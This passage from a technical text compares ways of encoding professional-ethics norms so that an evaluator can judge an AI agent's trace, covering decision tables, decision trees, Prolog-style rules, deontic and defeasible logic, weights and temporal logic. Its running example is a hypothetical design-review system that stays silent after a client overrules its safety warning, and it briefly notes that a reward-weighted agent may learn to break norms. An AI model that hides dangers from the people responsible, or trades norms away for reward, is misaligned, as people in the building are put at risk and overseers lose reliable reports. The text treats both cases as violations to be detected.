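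Yes-or-no columns also cannot record that a fact is unknown. Wijngaard (2020), in *First (and priority) hit policy are unpredictable with partial input*, complained to OMG that a table can select a lower row because the data for a higher row have not arrived. He proposed a policy that checks the rows in order and stops without an answer at any row that it can neither match nor rule out. OMG closed the request without a change because it held that a table behaves correctly if it gives the right output for the data it has. That position is defensible for software that will run the table again when more data arrive, but it is a poor fit for an evaluator, who may run the table once and publish the result.

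The encoder can handle this by adding "unknown" as a third answer. N1 then has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 sets of answers. Seventeen of them still have a definite verdict. For example, N1 doesn't apply if the client accepted the warning, whatever else is unknown. The verdict for the other ten is "undetermined". With dashes and combined entries, the encoder can fit all 27 into seven rows.

### Decision trees

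A tree for N1 checks three conditions in order: whether the client overruled the warning, whether anyone is in danger, and whether the system notified the engineer in charge. If the answer to either of the first two is no, the tree ends in a leaf marked "not applicable". For the third, yes leads to "complied" and no leads to "violated".

Each path from the root to a leaf is a complete justification of the verdict at that leaf. The silent balcony reviewer violated N1 because the client overruled its warning, people were in danger, and it told nobody before moving on. A developer who disputes this verdict has to challenge at least one of those three statements. The order of the questions also saves work, because nobody has to calculate the strength of the supports if the client accepted the warning.

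The four leaves match the four rows of the short table. Calvanese and colleagues used this correspondence to make their test tables by training decision trees on the loan data and turning each path into a row. Before the researchers damaged them, the tables had no gaps or overlaps, because every case takes exactly one branch at each question. A tree written by hand has the same guarantee only if the branches at each question cover every answer and don't overlap.

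The order of the questions affects the size of the tree. If the encoder first asked whether the system had notified anyone, they would have to repeat the questions about the client and the danger on both branches, and the tree would have six leaves instead of four.

Decision trees suit clinical guidelines because clinicians already work through the guidelines in order. A headache guideline lists the signs of an emergency first, and a doctor who finds one sends the patient to hospital without going on to the criteria for migraine. Many later questions make sense only after a particular answer to an earlier one. Laboratory thresholds also suit trees because they give yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient's level of prostate-specific antigen is below 20 micrograms per litre.

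Trees grow quickly when the conditions are independent, meaning that the answer to one neither settles another nor makes it irrelevant. Ten independent yes-or-no conditions that all affect the outcome can require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves, and twenty can require more than a million. Even a simple counting rule, such as a diagnosis of migraine that needs two of three features, takes six leaves if each question covers one feature. Five unrelated norms with four leaves each need 20 leaves as separate trees but up to 4⁵ = 1,024 as a single tree, so each norm should have its own tree.

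Drafting these trees by hand takes a specialist's time, so in *CPGPrompt*, Deng, Martin and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the first version. They gave it guidelines on headache and prostate cancer as text and a guideline on lower back pain as a flowchart, and prompted it to return named questions, criteria and actions in a fixed data format. They cut long texts into segments, had the model build a small tree for each, and merged the trees. Some nodes check a single feature, such as whether a headache peaks within seconds (a "thunderclap" headache). Others count how many features are present, which avoids the six leaves for migraine.

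People then checked every tree against its guideline. The model had sometimes miscounted how many criteria a diagnosis needed, or grouped related assessments too loosely. It also sometimes failed to treat a time limit, such as symptoms lasting more than a given number of weeks, as a condition. The team revised the prompts, regenerated the trees and corrected some feature names by hand. Deng and colleagues don't report how many errors they found, so it is hard to know how much work the language model saved.

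GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, applied a finished tree by answering the question at each node, and a log recorded the path. In MedDEx, a program applies the rules instead. Deng and colleagues tested the system on 323 invented patient notes and scored it with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of flagged cases that were right) with recall (the share of true cases the system found).

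| Guideline | Notes | Refer or not (F1) | Possible actions | Right action (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | 128 | 0.90 | 24 | 0.44 |
| Lower back pain | 99 | 1.00 | 7 | 0.72 |
| Prostate cancer | 96 | 1.00 | 11 | 0.77 |

The abstract gives slightly different figures for headache, 0.85 for referral and 0.47 for the right action. The high referral scores are little evidence that the method works well, because all 99 back pain notes and 91 of the 96 prostate notes called for a referral. A system that referred everyone would have scored 1.00 and 0.97 on those notes, and 0.87 on headache, just below the tree's 0.90. The tree's precision on headache was 0.82, which implies that it referred about 21 of the 30 patients who didn't need a referral.

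Much of that over-referral came from negation. The headache notes contained phrases like "denies neurological deficits", and the language model often favoured referral anyway. On the headache cases that met none of the guideline's criteria, the F1 for the right action was 0.06. Most of the back pain errors involved timing. The guideline separates a first episode within 12 weeks from pain within 12 weeks that has not improved after one to six weeks, and the model sometimes failed to combine two such phrases and took the wrong branch. Newer models would probably do better on both. But N1 also has a time-based condition, "before it starts another drawing", and computing that from the times in the trace is safer than asking a language model whether the note came soon enough.

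Another weakness of the test, which anyone copying the method should avoid, is that Deng and colleagues had a language model write the patient notes directly from the trees. If a tree misstated its guideline, the notes would repeat the mistake, and the test would score the system as correct for following it. Three clinicians reviewed ten notes per guideline and asked only for small changes of wording. Apart from that sample, the manual check of the trees was the only safeguard against a misread guideline.

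### Logic programs

A logic program consists of facts and rules. The lines below are written in the style of the programming language Prolog, where ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and". C can stand for any case and S for any number.

```
applies(C)        :- overruled(C), danger(C).
danger(C)         :- load_share(C, S), S < 100.
complied(C)       :- applies(C), notified(C).
violated(C)       :- applies(C), not notified(C).
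not_applicable(C) :- case(C), not applies(C).
```

case(balcony).    overruled(balcony).    load_share(balcony, 60).
case(stairwell).  overruled(stairwell).  load_share(stairwell, 85).
notified(stairwell).
```

The first five lines are N1. The rest are case facts for the balcony and an invented stairwell in the same building. The load share is the percentage of the prescribed load that the supports can carry, so a share under 100 counts as a danger.

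An evaluator gives the program a query, such as `violated(balcony)`. The interpreter finds a rule whose left side matches the query and must then establish `applies(balcony)` and `not notified(balcony)`. The first requires `overruled(balcony)`, which is among the facts, and `danger(balcony)`, which holds because 60 is less than 100. The interpreter then tries to prove `notified(balcony)` and fails, so it counts `not notified(balcony)` as true and answers yes. The chain of steps justifies the answer, much like a path in a decision tree. The query `violated(C)` makes the interpreter try every case, and it returns only the balcony.

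Logicians call this treatment of "not" negation as failure. The program treats a statement as false if it cannot show that the statement is true. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) gives a more cautious condition, that the statement "can be safely assumed to be false". Whether the assumption is safe depends on the records. If the system can reach the engineer only by email and the mail server keeps everything, the absence of a message on the server is good evidence that the system never sent one.

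In other cases the assumption fails. NSPE describes an engineer who believed that a building might collapse, told the client at once and phoned the county building official, who never called back. A trace containing only emails would omit that call. If the balcony reviewer had raised its alarm through an unlogged channel, the program would return "violated" even though the reviewer had done its duty. A missing record can also hide a real violation. If the trace doesn't show that the client overruled the warning, the program cannot establish that N1 applies and returns "not applicable".

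The encoder can guard against the false accusation by requiring positive evidence that the record is complete, replacing the rule for "violated" with these two:

```
violated(C)     :- applies(C), not notified(C), log_complete(C).
undetermined(C) :- applies(C), not notified(C), not log_complete(C).
```

If nobody has confirmed that the log is complete, the verdict is now "undetermined". Treating unproven facts as false caused the false accusation, but it now prevents one because an unconfirmed log counts as incomplete. The conditions in the trigger need similar protection.

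Another way is to require someone to state the negative fact explicitly. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, wrote rules for a customer-service chatbot, one of which makes an answer unethical if `not_correct` holds of it. With the underscore, `not_correct` is an ordinary condition that a person has to enter. If it were written with a space, as `not correct`, the rule would make every answer that nobody had verified unethical.

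Negation as failure is still useful because professional duties have exceptions. Dyoub and colleagues describe ethical rules as default rules, which hold unless something defeats them. In the rule for "violated", the catch-all condition that nothing else excuses the conduct becomes `not excused(C)`, and the encoder can add each new excuse as a separate line without changing the others. By contrast, adding a yes-or-no condition to a full decision table doubles its rows, from eight to sixteen.

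This ease of adding rules can also hide gaps. To cover the university's exit lights, the encoder would write a second rule for danger, `danger(C) :- lacks_exit_lights(C)`. Without that line, the program would treat the missing lights as no danger and return "not applicable", with no warning that a rule was missing. Answer set programming, a relative of Prolog, helps with contradictions but can't supply missing rules. It computes sets of conclusions that are consistent with each other, and a rule with an empty left side forbids a combination, so the encoder can state that no case may be both "complied" and "violated".

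### Choosing among the three

A decision table is the best starting point for a single norm with up to five or six conditions. Engineers can read it without training, and a program can prove that it has no gaps. With more than six conditions, a table that lists every combination of answers has more than 64 rows, and reviewers will stop reading it closely.

A decision tree is preferable when practitioners already ask the questions in a set order, as in triage, or when some facts are much harder to establish than others. It is a bad choice for a whole code of ethics, because most of the provisions apply at the same time.

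Logic programs are worth the extra difficulty when norms share definitions, accumulate exceptions, or refer to things that vary in number. A table has a fixed set of columns, so someone has to read forty emails and reduce them to one yes or no under "notified". A program can define notification as a message to a named person that identified the balcony and described the danger, then search the forty emails for one. However, fewer engineers can review a logic program, and for every "not", its writer must decide what a missing record means.

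The forms can also be combined. OMG's standard lets the output of one decision serve as the input to another, and a logic program can supply inputs to a table in the same way. For N1, a program could work out "danger" and "notified" from the detailed facts, and the short table, extended to allow for unknown answers, could turn them into a verdict that engineers can check quickly. In all three forms, however, "must notify" is only a label on a row, a leaf or a rule. A model that contained both N2 and N4 could return "violated" for one of them whatever the system did about the building department, without showing that the two duties conflict.

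## Handling duties, exceptions and conflicts between norms

If N2 is written in classical logic as an if-then statement about what happens, the model becomes inconsistent whenever the system violates the norm, which is the case the evaluator is looking for. Under this rule, the system notifies the building department if the client overrules the warning, people are in danger and the department is an appropriate authority. If those conditions hold and the system tells nobody, the rule implies that it notifies the department, while the case facts state that it does not. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the model would also prove that the supports are sound.

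The logic program for N1 avoided this because it attached the label "violated" only to cases without a notification. An encoder who also wants to detect conflicts, such as the one between N2 and N4, needs a way to write "the system ought to notify" that differs from "the system notifies" and has its own rules of inference. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, provides one.

### Standard deontic logic

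The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published the first plausible system in 1951. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, set out the version that logicians now treat as standard. It adds an operator O to ordinary logic. If n stands for "the system notifies the department", O(n) means that it is obligatory that the system notifies the department. With ¬ for "not", prohibition and permission follow by definition:

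- Forbidden: F(n) = O(¬n)
- Permitted: P(n) = ¬O(¬n)

A permission is therefore the absence of a prohibition. This definition is too weak for some professional norms. For example, a permission to disclose should cancel a duty of confidence, but adding P(n) to a model that already contains O(¬n) only creates a contradiction.

Two axioms govern the operator, with → for "if … then" and ∧ for "and":

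- K: O(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q))
- D: ¬(O(p) ∧ O(¬p))

Under axiom K, if it ought to be the case that p implies q, and p ought to be the case, then q ought to be the case. Under axiom D, nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden, so duties cannot conflict. A further rule makes every logical truth obligatory, which is harmless because nobody can violate a logical truth.

Logicians explain the operator in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. Each world has a set of ideal alternatives, and O(n) is true in a world if n is true in all of them. Axiom D requires every world to have at least one ideal alternative. Violations are possible because the actual world does not have to be ideal. When the balcony reviewer stays silent, O(n) and ¬n are both true, because it notifies the department in every ideal alternative but not in the actual world.

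N2 and N4 together give O(n) and O(¬n), which axiom D forbids. A program can therefore detect the conflict that the decision tables did not show, but only as a contradiction, and every statement follows from that too. In this logic, duties can never conflict, yet NSPE's Board found that they did in Case 89-7.

The standard logic also produces some odd duties. In Ross's paradox, "you ought to mail the letter" implies "you ought to mail the letter or burn it", because in every world where the letter is mailed, it is mailed or burnt. Likewise, if the balcony reviewer ought to notify the department, it ought to notify the department or delete the drawings. A system that deleted the drawings would fulfil this derived duty, so the evaluator should score only the listed norms, not others derived from them.

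### Chisholm's puzzle

A contrary-to-duty norm applies once someone has violated another norm. Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that standard deontic logic has trouble with such norms. In his example, a man ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He doesn't go. These sentences are plainly consistent, and none of them follows from the others. With g for "he goes" and t for "he tells them", the contradiction takes nine lines:

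| Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O(g) | Premise |
| 2 | O(g → t) | Premise |
| 3 | ¬g → O(¬t) | Premise |
| 4 | ¬g | Premise |
| 5 | O(g) → O(t) | Line 2 and axiom K |
| 6 | O(t) | Lines 1 and 5 |
| 7 | O(¬t) | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 8 | O(t) ∧ O(¬t) | Lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | ¬(O(t) ∧ O(¬t)) | Axiom D |

The two conditional norms differ in form, since the operator covers the whole conditional in line 2 but only the conclusion in line 3. An encoder might try to avoid the contradiction by using the same form for both. Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, used a theorem prover to examine the possible forms. In their variant, a man steals although he ought not to. He ought to be punished if he steals, and he ought not to be punished if he doesn't. The prover found the contradiction when the two conditionals had different forms.

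If the "ought" operator applies to each whole conditional, the contradiction disappears, but "it ought to be that if he steals, he is punished" follows from "he ought not to steal" alone. So does "it ought to be that if he steals, he burns down the shop", because no ideal world contains a theft. If the operator applies only to the conclusions, "if he doesn't steal, he ought not to be punished" follows from the mere fact that he steals, since an if-then statement with a false condition counts as true.

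Furbach and colleagues prefer this last version because it at least yields the conclusion that the thief ought to be punished. It also matches the norm records, in which a trigger leads to a duty, and the redundant norm would still have an effect in cases where nobody steals. However, this version implies both that the man ought not to steal and that he ought to be punished, so in every ideal world he is innocent and is punished anyway.

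Recording when things happen does not remove the difficulty, because it can arise without a sequence of events. Pigozzi and van der Torre repeat such a version by Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot: there ought to be no dog; if there is a dog, there ought to be a warning sign; if there is no dog, there ought to be no sign; and there is a dog.

Standard deontic logic is more useful for showing what a code would achieve if everyone obeyed it. Furbach and colleagues considered two hospital robots, one that could end a patient's life support and one that could delay pain medication, and four possible ethical codes. They proved that only one of the codes guarantees the best outcome. But the proof is about ideal worlds, so it assumes that both robots comply, which an evaluator can't do.

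### Obligation under a condition

The usual repair is dyadic deontic logic, which uses a two-place operator, O(A | B), meaning that A is obligatory given B. It replaces the division of worlds into ideal and non-ideal with a ranking from better to worse. O(A | B) is true if A holds in all the best of the worlds where B holds. Bengt Hansson, quoted by Pigozzi and van der Torre, described the idea as having to "make the best out of the sad circumstances".

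The following ranking satisfies all of Chisholm's sentences:

| Rank | Worlds |
|---|---|
| Best | He goes and tells them |
| Middle | He doesn't go and doesn't tell them |
| Worst | He goes without telling them; he tells them but doesn't go |

He goes in the best world of all, so he ought to go. He tells them in the best world where he goes, so he ought to tell them given that he goes. He keeps quiet in the best world where he stays at home, so he ought not to tell them given that he doesn't go. These norms don't contradict each other, and the encoder could drop or reverse any of them without affecting the truth of the others.

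The drawback is that a conditional duty no longer becomes a plain duty when its condition comes true. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them, and he doesn't go, but it doesn't follow that he has a plain duty not to tell them. His plain duty is still to tell them, because he does so in the best world of all. Most people would expect him to have a duty not to tell them once he has decided to stay at home.

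An evaluator therefore has to choose which facts to put in the condition. The condition should contain whatever was settled before the system had to act and nothing the system did afterwards, so the model has to record the order of events. The contrary-to-duty norm doesn't apply unless the condition includes the earlier violation. But if the condition also includes the conduct being judged, the logic can't classify that conduct as a violation. For example, given that the balcony reviewer told nobody, it told nobody even in the best remaining worlds, so the logic makes its silence obligatory.

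Exceptions cause a different problem. Suppose an engineer ought in general to keep a client's data confidential, but ought to disclose them if a court orders it. The best worlds overall contain no disclosure, but the best worlds with a court order do. None of the best worlds overall can therefore contain a court order, which implies that there ought not to be one. In this ranking, a court order makes a world worse than the best, as the man's failure to help his neighbours does. But the two cases should be judged differently, because an engineer who discloses under a court order has broken no duty, while the man who stays at home and keeps quiet has still broken his duty to go.

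### Defeasible rules and priorities

Defeasible deontic logic handles exceptions by letting one rule defeat another. Governatori, Palmirani and Asif describe a current version in NLL2FR 2025. A strict rule always applies when its conditions hold, which would suit "a message that describes the supports reveals information about the client's project". A defeasible rule applies unless another rule defeats it, and most professional norms fit this type. A defeater can block a conclusion but cannot establish one. A client's consent works this way because it lifts the prohibition on disclosure without obliging anyone to disclose. A priority determines which rule prevails when two rules apply and their conclusions conflict.

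Rules can define terms as well as impose duties. Governatori and colleagues encoded part of an Australian law that hides old, minor convictions from public view after a waiting period. The law defines this period as five years if the court dealt with the person as a minor and ten years "in any other case". An encoder can write a defeasible rule that sets ten years for everyone and a second rule that sets five years for minors, then give the second rule priority.

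An obligation stands only if the conditions of a rule supporting it are met and each applicable rule for the opposite conclusion ranks below some rule that supports the obligation. If two rules conflict and neither ranks higher, neither conclusion follows, so the conflict doesn't spread through the model as a contradiction would.

In the balcony case, let "tell" mean telling the building department about the supports. Suppose engineers have found that the department is an appropriate authority and that the client has not consented to any disclosure. The two norms and the priority are:

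```
N2:  overruled, danger, appropriate_authority  =>  O(tell)
N3:  client_information                        =>  O(not tell)
N2 > N3
```

The priority comes from the exception in section II.1.c, as the Board read it in its 1990 opinion, and not from the encoder's own view of what matters more. The table compares the verdicts with those from a model that applies each norm separately:

| Model | System tells the department | System stays silent |
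|---|---|---|
| Each norm on its own | N2 complied, N3 violated | N2 violated, N3 complied |
| Defeasible rules, no priority | Both undetermined | Both undetermined |
| Defeasible rules, N2 above N3 | N2 complied, N3 not applicable | N2 violated, N3 not applicable |

When the model applies each norm separately, the system violates one whatever it does. Without the priority, the defeasible rules establish no obligation. If an encoder translated that as "no duty applies", the model would clear a system that stayed silent, so it needs an explicit instruction to return "undetermined" whenever two applicable rules block each other. With the priority, the system commits a violation if it stays silent but not if it tells the department.

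The priority has a narrow effect. If the system also attached the developer's sales forecasts to its message, it would violate N3, because no rule requires that disclosure. The priority also has no effect when the client accepts the warning, because N2 then doesn't apply and nothing conflicts with confidentiality.

N4 is harder, because section III.4 has no exception for disclosures that the Code requires. If the encoder adds N4 without a further priority, N4 blocks N2 again and the verdict on silence goes back to undetermined. Robaldo's *Deontic Logic Reified* distinguishes resolvable conflicts, in which one norm is an exception to the other, from irresolvable ones, in which neither overrides the other. The conflict between N2 and N4 is irresolvable on the text of the Code alone. The Board's ruling in Case 89-7 supports placing N2 above N4, but the encoder should record that priority as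 an inference from one decision. Running the model with and without that priority would show which verdicts depend on the ruling.

The logic can also represent contrary-to-duty norms, through a chain of duties in which each one comes into force when someone violates the one before. In an example from Governatori and colleagues, a person must pay a fine, failing that do community service, and failing that go to prison. The following rule extends N2 in the same way. It is only an illustration, and nothing in NSPE's Code contains it:

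```
C1:  if N2 is violated  =>  O(report the omission to the engineer in charge)
```

If the silent system later reports its omission, the verdicts are "N2 violated" and "C1 complied". If it never reports the omission, it has violated both norms. If it told the department in time, C1 is not applicable. The evaluator should keep the two verdicts separate because the report doesn't undo the earlier silence, although it may well have given the engineer time to act. Without a priority between N2 and N3, C1 never comes into force, because the model does not establish that the system had a duty to tell anyone.

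### Translating "unless" into classical logic

Encoding exceptions does not always require a special logic. Townsend and colleagues' curtain rule for a care robot is a chain of "unless" clauses. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) shows how to rewrite such chains in classical logic.

Troquard and colleagues begin by defining "A unless B" as ¬B → A, which leaves open whether A holds when B is true. Many people would read "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" as implying that she doesn't attend if she is in Rome. That implication isn't part of the meaning, because a speaker can add "though if she is in Rome she may attend remotely" without contradiction. SLEEC rules normally specify what happens in the exceptional case, so "A unless B, in which case C" becomes (¬B → A) ∧ (B → C).

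Applying the definition repeatedly removes the nesting. For the curtains, a means that the user asks the robot to open them, d that the user is dressed and h that the user is highly distressed. The obligations are o (open the curtains), k (keep them closed) and s (explain why):

- a ∧ d → o
- a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → k ∧ s
- a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o

The letters o, k and s stand for obligations, not acts. If the robot ought to open the curtains and doesn't, o is still true and no contradiction arises. But the formulas contain nothing like axiom D, so they do not rule out that the robot ought both to open the curtains and to keep them closed. An encoder who wants a program to report such conflicts has to add the formula ¬(o ∧ k).

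The same rule in answer set programming, with longer names for readability, has four lines:

```
open(C)      :- asks(U,C), dressed(U).
open(C)      :- asks(U,C), not dressed(U), distressed(U).
closed(C)    :- asks(U,C), not dressed(U), not distressed(U).
explain(U,C) :- asks(U,C), not dressed(U), not distressed(U).
```

The two translations agree when all the facts are known, but they can differ when one is missing. Suppose the user is calm and asks for the curtains to be opened, but the robot can't tell whether the user is dressed. The classical formulas yield no definite duty. The answer-set program treats "the user is dressed" as false and so requires the robot to keep the curtains closed. That is a sensible precaution for a robot that has to act, but the classical result is better for an evaluator because it corresponds to "undetermined".

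Troquard and colleagues prove that working out what follows from a set of these rules is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast for every set of rules. This is unlikely to matter for a code of ethics with a few dozen norms.

A bigger limitation is the form of the rules. Each "unless" applies only inside the one before it, so the user's distress matters only if the user is undressed. Exceptions in professional codes are often independent of each other. For example, either a client's consent or a legal requirement lifts the duty of confidence, and neither is an exception to the other. Anyone encoding such exceptions would have to merge them into one condition or put them in an artificial order.

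Writing conflicting norms directly as answer-set rules doesn't resolve the conflict either. If N2 and N3 each hold unless the other does, the solver returns two answer sets, one with a duty to tell and one with a duty of silence. Governatori and colleagues cite work arguing that the semantics of answer set programming is unsuitable for reasoning about norms. They still use its fast solvers, but their program describes how defeasible deontic logic reaches its conclusions instead of encoding the norms directly.

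### Hooker's case against non-monotonic logic

Defeasible deontic logic is non-monotonic, meaning that a new fact can remove a conclusion. The balcony reviewer has a duty of silence, but the duty no longer holds once the model includes the fact that the client has overruled a warning about danger. Negation as failure is non-monotonic too. John Hooker of Carnegie Mellon University argues in a position paper in Nerode and Liu's *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024) that ethical tests don't need non-monotonic logic.

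Hooker starts from rules of the form "agent x does A when conditions C hold", and tests each one against a principle in the tradition of Kant. The reasons for an action must be consistent with the assumption that everyone to whom those reasons apply performs it. He writes the test for a particular agent a as:

◇P(∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

P means that something is possible, ◇ that it is rational to believe it on the available evidence, and ∀x that the rule holds for every agent. For example, an engineer might certify weak supports as safe because the city trusts engineers' certificates. If every engineer in that position did the same, the city would soon stop trusting the certificates. The engineer's reason would then no longer hold, so the rule fails the test.

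Hooker argues that exceptions do not require defeasible rules, because C already includes the circumstances. The test assesses an action such as disclosing client data for stated reasons in a stated situation, never in general. Nor does it need a non-monotonic logic, which describes how someone reasons towards a judgement, because the test only has to produce the judgement.

This is correct within limits, and it applies to professional norms as well as to Kantian ones. Once an encoder has fixed a finite list of conditions and every fact is known, each combination of facts has one verdict, so a decision table can list the verdicts without any rule defeating another. If the priority of N2 over N3 is written as an extra condition on N3 ("and the Code does not require disclosure"), the two models agree on every case.

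But someone has to work out the complete conditions first. In a professional code, the exceptions to one section may be in another section, a statute or a future Board opinion. Priorities let the encoder add a new exception as a rule and a line that ranks it, whereas complete conditions require the encoder to find and rewrite every rule that the exception affects. Robaldo argues that priorities are also much easier for lawyers, who need only state which norm is an exception to which. He adds that priorities keep the rules monotonic, but this is true only of each rule on its own, because a new fact can still remove conclusions from the overall set.

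Incomplete evidence is a further reason to use defeasible rules. An evaluator who must rule out every exception before applying a norm will return "undetermined" for many ordinary cases. A defeasible model lets the evaluator give a provisional verdict and withdraw it if, for example, a record of the client's consent turns up. Hooker's test poses a separate problem because it assesses an action together with its rationale. A trace shows what the balcony reviewer did, but the reviewer's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its conduct. N2 can be applied without knowing the reviewer's reasons, because silence violates it whatever the motive.

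Using both is probably the most practical approach. The encoder can write the norms as defeasible rules with priorities while the list is still changing. A program can then generate the complete table for engineers to review, if there are few enough conditions.

### Priorities or weights

A priority settles a conflict between norms by rank. Another way is to compare the outcomes of each action numerically. In *From Algorithmic Black Boxes to Adaptive White Boxes*, Martijn van Otterlo (2018) proposes writing a professional code of ethics as a decision-theoretic logic program, which combines rules like those in Prolog with probabilities and utilities (numbers for how good or bad an outcome is). The program calculates the expected utility of each available action and selects the action with the highest. Because a code of ethics leaves out a great deal, machine learning would then adjust the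 details from data.

Van Otterlo's simplest example is a self-driving car that must either hit a wall, killing its passenger, or drive on and kill everyone in front of it. The passenger's death counts as −30, a pedestrian's as −10 and a baby's as −20. With three pedestrians and a baby on the road, driving on scores −50, so the program chooses the wall. With only two pedestrians, driving on would score −20, and the program would kill them. Van Otterlo's point is that every reader can see the numbers that produced the choice. He also acknowledges that such a model has to measure all the victims on one scale.

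The example closest to a professional code concerns archivists, who have to decide which researcher may publish a document first. The program uses each researcher's citation record, social network and contacts to estimate their chance of making an impact. An important document is worth 100 with full impact, and a dull one is worth 1. The program gives the important document to Carol, who has a large network, and the dull one to Ann, for a total of 92.91. The result is close, because the stated probabilities give Carol a 92% chance of impact and Ann 91%.

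Van Otterlo asks where the numbers come from and suggests learning them. After training on about a dozen invented records, the program gives the important document to Dan. But the learned probabilities make both Dan and Carol almost certain to have an impact, so choosing Carol would lower the score by less than a millionth of a point. Van Otterlo warns that the learned values are only illustrative, but they show how a trivial difference can decide who gets the document.

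A more serious fault in the archive program, as a model of a professional norm, is that its rules and numbers, though open to inspection, encode a different value from the one in the archivists' code. The code that van Otterlo quotes requires that archives be "accessible to everyone", but the goal of his program is academic impact, which favours researchers who are already well known or well connected.

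In the balcony example, suppose that failing to warn the department scores −100 and disclosing each confidential document scores −10. If one drawing is enough to explain the danger, the system should send it. If a useful warning needs eleven drawings, the disclosures total −110 and the system should not send the warning. If N2 is instead ranked above N3, the system should send the warning however many drawings it needs.

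Weights have an advantage over a ranking when the danger is uncertain. If the chance that the supports will fail is p, silence has an expected penalty of 100p, so disclosing one drawing, which has a penalty of 10, is worthwhile when p is above 10%. A ranking cannot take p into account, so the norm's trigger needs a threshold, such as the load that the building code prescribes, and all loads above it are treated alike.

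The same choice arises when developers train systems to follow norms. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes one design in which an agent pursues its reward but puts compliance with norms first. In another, judging components assess the agent's conduct against moral values, and the design converts their judgements into a number and combines it with the main task's reward. An agent with the second design may learn to break a norm whenever the task's reward is large enough.

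Priorities are a better basis than weights for judging conduct. Van Otterlo's programs are designed to choose actions. If an evaluator used one to assess the silent system, the result would be that silence scored 90 points less than sending one drawing. That isn't a finding of misconduct, and the size of the gap depends on numbers that no engineering body has approved. NSPE's Code ranks the duty to notify above confidentiality through its own exception, but it sets no rate for trading one against the other. Weights are easier to justify after the verdicts have been reached, when the evaluator has to decide how much each violation should count towards a score.

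## Handling deadlines and the order of steps

N1 requires the balcony reviewer to notify the engineer in charge before it starts another drawing. The decision table reduced that to one column, "notified in time", which somebody had to fill in beforehand. Many professional norms depend on order or timing. A records clerk has to check a caller's identity before releasing a medical record, a doctor has to report some infections within a set time, and a nurse has to watch a sedated patient until the patient wakes. SOPBench, a benchmark for language-model agents, tests procedures of this kind. Temporal logics put the order and the deadline into the formula, so a program can check them against the trace.

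### Always, eventually, next and until

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977, treats a trace as a line of successive moments. It adds four main operators to ordinary logic:

| Operator | Written | True at a given moment if |
|---|---|---|
| Always | □p | p holds at that moment and every later one |
| Eventually | ◇p | p holds at that moment or some later one |
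| Next | ○p | p holds at the following moment |
| Until | p U q | q holds then or later, and p holds at every moment before q does |

An encoder might write the clerk's duty as ¬release U checked, meaning that the clerk doesn't release the record until the identity check is done. This has two faults. The clerk could check one caller and then release records to everybody, and the formula is false if no check ever takes place, even if the clerk never releases anything. A better version applies to each request and lets the clerk refuse:

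□(request → ((¬release U checked) ∨ □¬release))

The nurse's duty needs a similar addition, because "monitored U awake" is false if the patient never wakes, even if the nurse monitored the patient throughout. But the encoder should keep the plain "until" in N1, □(overruled ∧ danger → (¬new_drawing U notified)), because with the addition, a system that told nobody could comply by never starting another drawing.

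The "next" operator rarely suits a professional duty because it refers to the next entry in the trace. A harmless log entry between the refusal and the notice would change the verdict.

### A 24-hour duty to notify

LTL can express order but not elapsed time. Metric temporal logic adds a time interval to the operators, so that ◇[0,24] p means that p holds at some point in the next 24 hours. If the encoder assumes a deadline of 24 hours in place of "before it starts another drawing", N1 becomes:

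□(overruled ∧ danger → ◇[0,24] notified)

The two traces below differ only in when the system writes to the engineer in charge. The supports are too weak throughout, so "danger" is always true.

| Hour | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | System warns the client | System warns the client |
| 2 | Client overrules the warning | Client overrules the warning |
| 9 | System starts another drawing | System starts another drawing |
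| 20 | System notifies the engineer | – |
| 30 | – | System notifies the engineer |
| 72 | Run ends | Run ends |

"Always" means that the evaluator must check the part in brackets at every moment. At every hour except 2, the client isn't overruling anything, so the condition is false and the if-then statement holds automatically. At hour 2 the condition is true, and the system has until hour 26 to give notice. In trace A the notice arrives at hour 20, so the verdict is "complied". In trace B no notice has arrived by hour 26, so the verdict is "violated", and the notice at hour 30 doesn't change it. With the original deadline, the system would have violated N1 in both traces at hour 9, so the verdict on trace A depends on which deadline the encoder chooses.

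The formula works only if "overruled" is true at the moment of refusal and false afterwards. If the encoder treats it as a lasting fact, the duty starts again at every later moment. Trace A then fails, because "overruled" is still true at hour 21 and no notice follows between hours 21 and 45.

A second problem is that the formula is also true of a run in which the client accepts the warning and the duty never arises. To distinguish this case from a fulfilled duty, the program has to check for the trigger separately and return "not applicable" if it finds none.

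### Runs that stop before the deadline

Suppose the evaluator stops the run at hour 10 and the system has told nobody. Had the run continued, the system might have written to the engineer at hour 15 or stayed silent past hour 26. The trace is consistent with both, so the verdict is undetermined.

In three-valued LTL, a formula is true of an unfinished trace if every possible continuation satisfies it, false if every continuation violates it, and inconclusive otherwise. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024), in *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations*, define these values through "definitive prefixes", beginnings of a trace that already determine whether the formula holds. They prove that the results correspond to those of ordinary LTL. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) concludes that the three-valued version is a more detailed presentation of LTL and not a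 separate logic, so an encoder can keep the same formulas.

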